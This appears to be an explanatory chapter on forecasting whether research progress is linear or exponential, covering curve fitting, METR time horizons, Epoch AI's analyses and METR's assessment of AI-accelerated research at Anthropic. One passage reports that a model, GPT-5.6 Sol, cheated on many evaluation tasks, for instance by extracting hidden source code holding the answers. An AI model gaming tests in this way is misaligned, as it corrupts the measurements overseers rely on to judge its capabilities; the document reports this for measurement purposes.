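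### Choosing measures for a young programme

The cost of repeating a result and the time between milestones are the most useful pair of measures early on, partly because one can improve without the other. If old results get cheaper to repeat every year but the gaps between milestones stay the same, the programme is getting better at what it could already do, and each new step may be getting harder. More staff or money is the most likely explanation if milestones arrive faster while the cost of repeating old results stays flat. Both measures require someone to start keeping records early, when there are few results to record.

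| Measure | Data needed | Earliest stage at which it works | How easily people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of repeating a fixed result | Hours and bills for the same kind of result in at least three different years | A few years after the first success | Fairly easily, by building tools for that result; less so if an outsider picks the examples |
| Milestone intervals | A dated list written in advance, with ratings of each step's size | After four or five milestones | Easily if the wording is loose, and very easily if they choose the list afterwards |
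| Paired comparison | About twenty results spread over several years, and a dozen or more independent experts | Once experts can see what the results led to | Moderately, by choosing friendly judges |
| Patent centrality | At least 100 patents and the citations linking them to others | Usually after the technology is well established | With difficulty, because it depends partly on whom later inventors cite |
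| Disruption index | Complete reference lists and five years of citations | Five years after the first papers | Fairly easily, by citing less earlier work |
| Number of papers | A publication database | At once | Very easily, by splitting one result into several papers |

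## Fitting a curve to a short record

Suppose a programme has recorded a measure of its progress, such as the cost of repeating an old result, once a year for four years. Several curves will usually fit all four readings closely, but extending them may give finishing dates decades apart.

### How long the curves agree

A quantity that starts at 1 and grows by 20% a year gives yearly readings of 1, 1.2, 1.44 and 1.73. The best straight line through these points comes within 2.5% of each one. Few measures of research are that accurate, so nobody could tell from the four readings whether the growth was linear or exponential. Ten years after the first reading, the exponential reaches 6.2 and the line 3.4.

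An S-curve is even harder to tell from an exponential. One that starts at 1% of its ceiling is only 9% below the pure exponential when it reaches 10%. The shortfall stays roughly equal to the share of the ceiling reached, so an observer whose readings could be wrong by a factor of two can't detect a ceiling until the programme is about halfway to it. Detection is harder still if the observer doesn't know the original growth rate and has to estimate it, because the estimate will be slightly low, and an exponential with that lower rate stays within 1.3% of the S-curve from 1% to 10% of the ceiling.

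Epidemiologists face the same problem in outbreaks. Castro, Ares, Cuesta and Manrubia (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, fitted a model of infection and lockdown to the Covid-19 epidemic in Spain. They could not tell from a slowdown in new infections during the growth phase when the peak would come, or whether the lockdown was strong enough to produce one. The trajectories that fitted the data stayed close briefly, then diverged very fast. This also happened with artificial data that contained no errors, so better record-keeping would not have solved the problem. They concluded that forecasters can only give probabilities for the different outcomes.

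### Letting the data choose the shape

Instead of trying curves one at a time, a forecaster can fit a single equation that covers most of them. Viboud, Simonsen and Chowell (2016) proposed one for epidemics in *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase of infectious disease outbreaks*:

dC/dt = rCᵖ

Here C is the total number of cases so far, r sets the speed and p sets the shape. This is Ord's equation with different letters, running from linear growth at p = 0 through exponential at p = 1 to hyperbolic above that. For p below 1 the solution is

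C(t) = [C₀^(1−p) + (1−p)rt]^(1/(1−p))

so with p = 0.9 the total eventually grows like the tenth power of time.

Real epidemics often don't start out growing exponentially as textbook ones do, even though each infected person infects others. Viboud and her co-authors fitted the equation to 20 outbreaks and found p above 0.9 for smallpox in Khulna, Bangladesh, in 1972 and for the 1918 influenza in San Francisco. Across districts in the West African Ebola epidemic, p averaged 0.59 and was as low as 0.14. A process that feeds on itself therefore doesn't necessarily grow exponentially.

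Small differences in p have large effects on a forecast. If a programme starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate that would double it every year, it reaches 8 after three years with p = 1 and 6.6 with p = 0.9. After ten years the figures are 1,024 and 194.

To estimate p, one can take logarithms of both sides:

log(gain per year) = log r + p × log(level)

On a chart with two logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope p. The estimate of p improves with the number of gains and, above all, with the range of levels they cover. Suppose a programme takes a reading at every doubling, and each reading has a random error of 10%. A gain is the difference between two readings, so its error is larger, about 22%. The record must then cover about five doublings for the gap between p = 1 and p = 0.8 to be twice the standard error of the estimate, and about eight for the gap between 1 and 0.9.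 If the readings have errors of 25%, these figures rise to about nine and fifteen doublings.

The Human Genome Project's counts of finished sequence can be used for a hindcast, a test that uses only the data available at a past date. By March 1999 the project had four counts, and the three gains between them give p = 0.6. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.8 to 3.0, which covers everything from shrinking gains to strongly hyperbolic growth. Adding the three later counts raises the estimate to 0.7 and narrows the interval to between 0.58 and 0.83. That rules out both linear and exponential growth, but the last of those counts came in April 2003, when the project was over.

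### The seven-month doubling time

METR's record of time horizons is long when measured in doublings, with nearly twelve from GPT-2 to o3. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months, and METR reports that an exponential fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

An exponential has a fixed doubling time, but METR's estimate gets shorter when the fit starts in a later year. The table gives the doubling times from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which recalculated the horizons after METR enlarged its set of tasks. The last column extends each of the new trends for a year from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours.

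| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Forecast one year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 93 hours |

Part of the difference comes from the change of tasks. On the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the line through them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But the doubling time was already shorter for recent models on the old tasks, so the new tasks can't explain the whole difference.

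Errors in the human timings seem to matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. None of the variations changed the doubling time by more than 10%, though a systematic error in the timings could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. An error that grows with task length could still change the trend. For example, ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, and METR's published data can't rule this out.

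Another check is to compare horizons at different success rates. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, put the recent doubling time at about three and a half months and predicted a return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. Commenters noticed that the horizons at 80% success had not jumped as the 50% horizons had. On the 80% chart, Opus 4.6 lay on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. The two sets of horizons had previously moved together, so some suspected that noise had inflated the latest 50% horizons.

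Combining groups that grow at different speeds can also make steady growth look like acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total grows, the combined growth rate rises towards tenfold even if neither company speeds up. A research programme with one fast group and several slow ones would show the same pattern, so it helps to plot each group separately.

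### A ceiling of three and a half hours

In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania challenged METR's exponential fit in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its inflection point was 6 June 2025, which suggests growth was already slowing. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, or a typical error of about 5 minutes rather than 18.

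Most of this advantage comes from how the errors were counted. METR had chosen its exponential to minimise squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while the S-curve minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. The table shows how differently the two methods count three possible misses.

| Miss | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% too high for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 minutes) | 299 | 0.009 |
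| Twice too high for GPT-4 (5.4 minutes) | 29 | 0.48 |
| A hundred times too high for GPT-2 (2 seconds) | 11 | 21 |

When a curve is fitted in minutes, a slight miss on the newest model counts 27 times as much as a hundredfold miss on the oldest. The best curve therefore follows the last few models closely. Those models had been gaining a fairly similar number of minutes each month, as happens in the middle of an S-curve. When the curve is fitted in logarithms, the same proportional miss counts equally for every model, so the best curve fits the whole period since 2019.

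The right fitting method depends on how the size of the measurement errors varies between models. METR's 95% interval for GPT-4 runs from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes and the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 81 to 411 minutes, so both horizons could be off by a factor of about two in either direction. These errors are roughly equal in logarithms but very unequal in minutes, which favours METR's method. A curve that typically comes within 5 minutes of these points is fitting some of their noise. Ge and his co-authors acknowledge that comparing curves fitted by different methods is unfair. They present the S-curve as a plausible alternative and say they didn't set out to make a rigorous forecast.

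Still, the S-curve implies a ceiling, which can be checked against later models. Ge and his co-authors don't state the ceiling, but a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point. METR estimated a horizon of 94 minutes for o3, released seven weeks before the inflection point, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released five weeks after it. The level at the inflection point is therefore about an hour and three-quarters, which puts the ceiling at about three and a half hours.

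One model had already passed the ceiling. In December 2025, METR had published a horizon of 4.8 hours for Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models. The interval for that estimate started at 1.8 hours, so the true horizon could still have been below the ceiling. Eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR added Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. Some of the gap between that estimate and the ceiling comes from the change of tasks, which raised most of the recent horizons. Doubling the June 2025 level, as measured on the new tasks, gives a ceiling of 5.4 hours, which is still less than half of Opus 4.6's estimate.

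People who extended the exponential also guessed too low. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. The long-run trend alone implied somewhat less than 20. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March a single release had already reached half of the forecast 24 hours, and the forecast looked much too conservative.

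The tasks could not show how much too conservative the estimate was. Understanding AI pointed out that Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. That made it impossible to tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

METR (2026) had a worse version of this problem in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated on many tasks, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. The highest is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, which equals over a year of progress at the fastest rate in METR's record and about two and a half years at the slowest.

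*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's new set of tasks, some of which would take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially in November, but models were weaker at work that needs judgement. For example, METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

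Horizons on real work may also differ a lot from extrapolated ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of that size would be weak evidence about the shape of growth, since some kinds of work have always had shorter horizons than others. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, so the trends differ too, at least over those four months.

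### Exponential growth from stacked S-curves

Ge and his co-authors have a better argument than their single S-curve. They suggest that AI capability is the product of several technologies, each of which follows an S-curve of its own, and they prove what happens to such a product. Let

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

where x is time, σ is the logistic function, k is the number of technologies and α, which must be at least 2, is the gap between one inflection point and the next. Before the first technology levels off, all k are growing exponentially and the product grows like e^(kx). As each one levels off, the growth rate falls by one step. After the last, f stays between ¼ and 1.

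With three technologies that each double every year, the total at first grows eightfold a year. It grows fourfold a year once one of them has levelled off, twofold once two have, and stops growing once all three have. A programme can therefore grow exponentially for a long time even if every part of it has a ceiling, and the total alone doesn't show how many technologies are still growing. Curve-fitting also can't show whether another technology will arrive, which, as the paper says, is a question about the field.

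The theorem doesn't quite match METR's record, however, because METR's doubling times got shorter. In the theorem's formula, the growth rate can only fall, since all k technologies are present from the start. To allow for faster growth, Ge and his co-authors fitted a model that multiplies the capability of the basic language model by (1 + a reasoning term). Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, date from late 2024. In the fitted model, reasoning adds almost nothing at first, and growth can speed up when its contribution starts to rise quickly.

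This model put the inflection point for the basic technology in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. It predicted almost the same horizons as METR's exponential until early July 2026, then a plateau. By then METR's old tasks had become too easy to show which forecast was right. In November METR reported exponential growth on its new tasks, which is evidence against a plateau, at least for work that a computer can check.

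### Eight curves on four measures

A curve with more parameters will nearly always fit past data better, so a fairer test is how well each curve predicts data that wasn't used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this with four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Progress on scales like these had looked roughly linear, and Epoch AI wanted to know whether it had accelerated.

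It compared eight candidates:

1. a straight line;
2. two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest;
3. a line with at most one bend, placed wherever the data suggested;
4. a line with an added term that accelerates slowly, like a logarithm;
5. a quadratic;
6. a power law;
7. an exponential, which for the logarithm of the time horizon means an exponential of an exponential;
8. a hyperbola.

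Epoch AI tested the curves on the ECI with an expanding window. It fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's errors on later ones, then added the next model to the data and repeated the process until the data ran out. The main score, chosen beforehand, was the error over the following six months. Epoch AI also dropped observations one at a time to check whether the choice of best curve depended on a single model. If another curve beat the best one in at least 5% of these trials, Epoch AI counted it among the best too.

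Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The pair of separate lines predicted them best overall. It shows a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, then progress two to three times as fast. For example, in the scores published by Epoch AI, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 133 in September 2024. A straight line through those two scores reaches 136 by August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150.

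For any single measure, though, several of the other accelerating curves fit about as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate. Their forecasts differ greatly, because the pair of lines continues at a constant pace after the jump, while the quadratic and the hyperbola keep speeding up.

The three measures also provide less evidence than three independent ones would. All of them sped up around the same time, so they may reflect a single event, and one acceleration can't show whether another will follow. They also mostly cover programming and mathematics, where AI companies have concentrated their training because a computer can check the answers.

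WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests this is because a model gets only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. It adds that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a bend hard to detect. WeirdML was also the only measure that did not combine different sets of tasks. That fits Lewis's suspicion that mixing old and new tests produced some of the apparent acceleration, though one exception is weak evidence.

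The same dispute came up again in November 2026 over a much shorter record, the data behind METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart with other trend lines and found that the points also fit well with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. dprkay accepts that METR had ruled out a jump with no change of pace. But two of the unreleased models on the chart have the same dates as public ones, and each probably shares an underlying model with its public counterpart, in which case the chart has fewer independent observations than points.

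### Choosing the test in advance

Much of the disagreement over time horizons comes from choices that analysts could have made before seeing the results. Researchers who want to know whether their programme's progress is linear or exponential should write down in advance what they will measure, the date of the first reading they will use, and whether they will calculate errors in the original units or in logarithms. They should also decide how to treat awkward cases such as cheating, because the choice of rule for cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's result by a factor of more than twenty.

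The rival curves should go on the same list. A reasonable minimum is a straight line, an exponential, an S-curve, and a one-off jump followed by the old pace. People tend to leave out the jump, although a new machine or method often produces one. Each curve should have fewer adjustable numbers than there are readings, preferably far fewer. A logistic S-curve has three, so it will fit almost any four rising readings.

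The analyst then sets aside the latest readings, fits every curve to the earlier ones and compares their predictions with the readings set aside. If the record is very short, this test will be weak and several curves will probably pass it. The forecast should then include all of them. Ho and colleagues extended a straight line in their capability score to October 2028 and got a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Even this wide interval assumes that the line stays straight, and they warn that the forecast ignores whatever is driving the trend.

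Finally, the forecast should give the date by which new readings could distinguish the curves that still fit the data. In the example of 20% growth, the exponential reaches 3.0 in year 6 and the line reaches 2.4, a gap that readings accurate to 10% should reveal. Time horizon readings can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, so two forecasts must differ about fourfold before a single reading can distinguish them. Forecasts with doubling times of 196 and 89 days differ by that much after about eleven months, but those with doubling times of 196 and 131 days take a little over two years. A funder who has to decide sooner needs a plan that works under either forecast, or some evidence about why the programme is growing.

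## Looking for what would make progress compound

If progress is doubling only because the budget is growing, the doubling will end when the budget levels off, but it can continue if each result makes the next one quicker to get. A forecaster therefore has to ask whether the programme's output speeds up its next step, or whether growing inputs (researchers, money, computing power and data) explain all of the progress.

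### The research production equation

Economists commonly describe research with the equation

dA/dt = δ·S^λ·A^φ

where A is the level the programme has reached and dA/dt is how fast that level rises. S is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and with a lower λ they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ sets how past progress affects present speed. It is positive if earlier results make new ones easier, and negative if the easy results have gone and the rest are harder. The constant δ covers everything else, such as the quality of the researchers' tools.

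With constant effort, this is Ord's equation, with φ in place of r. Progress is then exponential only if φ is exactly 1. But growing effort can produce exponential progress even when φ is below 1. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ·S^λ·A^(φ−1). The last factor shrinks as A rises, and the growth rate stays constant only if effort grows just fast enough to make up for it. This happens when

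growth rate of A = [λ/(1 − φ)] × growth rate of S.

The ratio λ/(1 − φ) is the return on effort, the number of times output doubles each time effort doubles. If λ = 1 and φ = ½, the ratio is 2, so if effort doubles every two years, output doubles every year. The table shows what happens to such a programme if its effort stops growing when A = 1.

| Years later | A if effort keeps growing | A if effort stays constant |
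|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 |

If effort stays constant, the programme still adds more every year, but its growth is quadratic rather than exponential. The difference is hard to see in the first year but very large by the tenth.

If the programme's own output does the research, effort rises in proportion to A and the equation becomes dA/dt = δ·A^(λ+φ). Growth is exponential if λ + φ = 1, which means a return on effort of 1, and hyperbolic if the sum and the return are higher. The programme in the table has a return of 2. It would slow down if its human effort stopped growing, but it would keep accelerating if its output replaced that effort.

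### More researchers for the same pace

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb made the best-known measurements of this kind in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort behind it. Their most famous case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. By 2014, maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by nearly 7% a year. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

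Moore's law therefore stayed steadily exponential because research effort kept growing. But over those four decades the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while effort doubled only about four times, a return of about five doublings per doubling of effort. If better chips could have done the work of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated. So progress can compound even when research productivity is falling, depending on how much of the effort the output can replace.

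Thomas Philippon doubts that productivity grows exponentially. In *Additive Growth* (2022), he argues that productivity in rich economies rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. On this view, new ideas add to what people can do rather than multiply it, so the growth rate should fall as productivity rises.

One reply is that linear and exponential growth are hard to tell apart. Productivity that grows by 1.3% a year for sixty years a little more than doubles, and a straight line can stay within 6% of it throughout. Another is that Philippon allows for occasional breaks, such as one in the United States in the 1930s, after which the yearly addition was larger. Over a long enough period, a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, looks a lot like an accelerating curve. In any case, research effort was growing the whole time, so even if the yearly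 additions were constant, each researcher was adding less.

### Input accounting for a single project

A single project rarely has enough data to estimate λ and φ, but a forecaster can ask the same questions in four steps.

1. List the inputs and how much each has grown.
2. Estimate how much the project would have produced with its inputs held at their starting level.
3. Ask what caused the improvement that remains, and whether the project's own results contributed to it.
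4. Find the slowest step that this feedback doesn't touch.

An imaginary team that explains how small neural networks work produces 10 explanations in its first year and 80 in its fourth, doubling its output every year. Its staff grows from 5 to 20 over the same period. With only 5 people, it would have produced about 20 explanations in the fourth year, so hiring accounts for two of the three doublings.

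The third doubling came from software that the team built out of its earlier explanations, which is real feedback. At first an explanation took 800 hours: 440 for writing code and running experiments, 200 for thinking of hypotheses and 160 for checking the answer. The software cut the 440 hours to 40, which halved the total to 400. Even if the software became infinitely fast, the total would fall only to 360, so this feedback can add little more speed unless it also shortens the other steps. If it cut the time spent on hypotheses to zero as well, the 160 hours of checking would still limit the team to two and a half times its present pace.

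Jones (2025) gives a general version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In his model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how well they do them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the work. If machines account for 30% of research spending, making them 10% better speeds up progress by only about 3%. Machines that are infinitely good at half the tasks double the pace if the other half is a strict bottleneck, or quadruple it if the bottleneck is milder (θ = −1 in Jones's model).

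### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI research is the obvious place to look for feedback because AI systems can do some of the work of improving AI. The best-documented case is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

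The main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this figure may be lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests. If the first explanation is right, part of Anthropic's apparent acceleration is an artefact.

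Anthropic had reached a similar figure on its own. In August it said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, its central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below a twofold speedup. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. This is weaker support than a second study would be, because the data came from the same company.

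The most ordinary explanation would be that Anthropic had started training its models with more computing power. METR, which had the company's training data, is confident that this isn't the cause. Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that progress sped up roughly twofold while growth in training compute did not. Steady growth in compute can explain why progress continued at its old pace, but not why that pace doubled.

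METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the present acceleration, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, when the faster pace began. The redactions cover much of the basis for this split, including, Cotra writes, METR's reasons for crediting AI. They also cover the details of the other factors and METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has more than one plausible interpretation. The 80% is therefore a judgement by people who saw the data, and outsiders cannot reproduce it.

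### Other causes of the faster pace

Training compute has been ruled out, but researchers also use computing power for experiments to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, with compute meaning computing power for research. If AI doubles what researchers can do, the company has a strong incentive to double the computing power for their experiments, since an untested idea is worth little. When both double, 55% of the credit goes to labour. Applying that share to METR's 80% reduces the part credited to AI to 44%.

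The argument assumes that Anthropic could get the extra computing power at a reasonable price. Chips are scarce, and a chip running experiments can't be used for training or for serving customers. If the company could expand its experiments only a little, AI deserves more of the credit. Tadepalli's point still matters for forecasting, because even if AI was the reason Anthropic wanted more computing power, somebody has to keep supplying it.

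*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short online posts, offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and AI agents were still too weak to have helped much with research. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have started large-scale training for reasoning about a year later than OpenAI. This fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It is less clear how it would explain METR's judgement that AI accounts for most of the speed now, but the evidence for that judgement is redacted.

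Anthropic's account of one model also suggests that AI doesn't deserve all the credit for faster progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines the large jump in capability that came with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, during the period of faster progress that METR identified. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic was confident that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. It said this was the evidence it was least able to support publicly.

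### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, used a three-step calculation to work out what a doubling of the overall pace implies about the speed of Anthropic's researchers.

The first separates better methods from more computing power. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", Anthropic's name for improvements that get the same result with less computing power. Since training compute kept growing at its old pace, the multipliers had to supply all of the acceleration. If they normally supply a share s of progress, they must grow 1 + 1/s times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

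Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. On those figures, s is about 45% and the multipliers must grow 3.2 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* puts s at 60–80%, so they must grow 2.3 to 2.7 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

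In the second step, from multipliers to labour, Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Progress on multipliers then rises with the square root of labour, so researchers have to work 4 to 9 times as fast.

The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the number of human researchers still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to help more every month just to keep the pace constant. After several months, the help needed reaches Cotra's figure of about tenfold, meaning that each researcher in effect gets ten days of work out of each day. That is worth more than ten times the staff, because large teams lose time to coordination.

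The second step is the most sensitive. The table applies other assumptions to it, before any allowance for harder ideas.

| Assumption | Speed-up in labour needed |
|---|---|
| Cotra's: labour and experiments matter equally | 4–9 times |
| Greenblatt's weight for labour, 0.55 | 3.5–7.4 times |
| Labour matters much less, with a weight of 0.3 | 10–39 times |
| Computing power for experiments grows in step with labour | 2–3 times |
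| Overall pace rose 1.4 times, not 2; multipliers supply 60–80% of progress | 2.3–2.8 times |

Tadepalli's objection corresponds to the fourth row. If Anthropic expanded its experiments as fast as AI sped up its researchers, the first two steps imply a two- or threefold speed-up, not a four- to ninefold one.

A different method also gives a lower estimate. Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing else got faster, total output rose by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

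That figure hardly changes with how easily code and other work can replace each other. If other work can't easily replace coding, for example, researchers would have shifted their time away from code, and only an enormous speed-up could have produced eight times as much of it, but these two effects nearly cancel. Code quality is a bigger worry. If AI uses 1.8 times as many lines to do the same job, the estimate falls to about 2, and researchers may also be writing code they barely need. Kwa settles on about 2.5.

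If multipliers supply 70% of progress, Cotra's first two steps convert a 2.5-fold speed-up in labour into a 1.4-fold increase in the overall pace. This is also METR's figure when it includes every developer's models. Kwa's estimate describes the spring and leaves out any help with work other than coding, so it doesn't refute a tenfold speed-up in October. But for that to have happened, Anthropic's researchers would have had to speed up very quickly over the summer.

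Cotra points out that Anthropic staff's informal estimates of about a twelvefold speed-up agree with hers, though people have a poor record of judging their own speed. Redwood Research had thought even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Its definition was demanding: Anthropic would have to be equally happy to give up AI altogether and have each employee do four hours of work in every hour.

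### Whether the loop can outrun diminishing returns

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether progress would keep accelerating if AI took over all the research, assuming that the amount of hardware stays fixed and only software improves. It weighs the feedback from better AI researchers against the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

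Forethought estimates the return on research effort by comparing two growth rates. The first is the growth of software efficiency, which rises when a system needs less computing power for the same performance. Training efficiency doubled about every 16 months in image recognition and every 8 months in language models, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running language models of a given quality halved every 3.6 months, but that includes the effects of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Forethought settles on a doubling time of about six months for software efficiency. The second rate is the growth in the number of human researchers, which Forethought finds was probably slower. If so, the return on effort is above 1, and fully automated research would accelerate.

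This comparison attributes improvements to researchers alone, although growing computing power also contributed. As a rough calculation, suppose staff doubled every year, computing power tripled (Kwa's figure for recent growth), and the two combine according to Greenblatt's formula. Research effort then grew 2.4-fold a year while software improved fourfold, a return of about 1.6. But if computing power stops growing, AI can add only to the labour part of research effort. The relevant return is then 0.55 × 1.6, or about 0.9, and progress slows.

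With a software doubling time of 14 months, at the slow end of the range, the return would be below 1 even if AI could expand both parts. Reasonable inputs give returns both above and below 1, so the estimate can't settle the question.

In response to the problem of fixed hardware, Forethought argues that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. The same chips can then run more experiments, which moves the return back towards 1.6. Better AI systems may also improve the quality of research as well as the quantity, and a measure of efficiency would not capture the gain in quality.

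The main question is whether small experiments reveal what works in large models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives reason to doubt that they do. Much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scale, and most software progress may come from better data. If so, a company with fixed hardware would lose one source of its software progress. Epoch AI adds that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten.

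Davidson uses METR's findings to reassess the three-stage loop, in which better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models.

He revised his view of the first stage most, because about two years of progress on the index seems to have produced far more research labour than he expected. He changed his view of the second stage only slightly. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, but computing power could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no significant bottleneck over the next twelve months, though it isn't confident. On the third stage, he thinks effort may produce slightly more progress than he had believed, since some of the acceleration in late 2025 seems to have come without extra effort.

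Davidson concludes that accelerating progress has become more likely but that it "could still go either way". He also notes that anyone who doubts AI caused the speed-up has to attribute it to another change, such as more hiring, more experiments or easier problems.

### One faster rate and a rising rate

A programme can speed up once without compounding. In the earlier example with λ = 1 and φ = ½, growing effort makes output double every year. If a new tool doubles every researcher's speed and then never improves, δ doubles once, and the growth rate doubles with it. The growth rate then falls, because the programme uses up its easier problems sooner. It is 1.5 times the old rate after one year, 1.3 times after two and 1.1 times after four. In the long run it returns to the rate that the growth of effort allows.

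Over its first year, this programme grows on average about 1.7 times as fast as before. That is within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, even though the programme has no feedback after the first day. A year of faster progress at Anthropic could therefore reflect either a single improvement in how its researchers work or the start of a loop in which each model speeds up work on the next.

Some evidence favours the feedback loop. Mowshowitz notes that the unreleased models on METR's chart count against a one-off jump as the only explanation. And if ideas get harder to find, as Cotra describes, AI's help must keep growing just to hold the pace at twice the old one. But that growth could come from a series of separate improvements, such as automating coding and then analysis, and it could end when the remaining tasks prove hard to automate.

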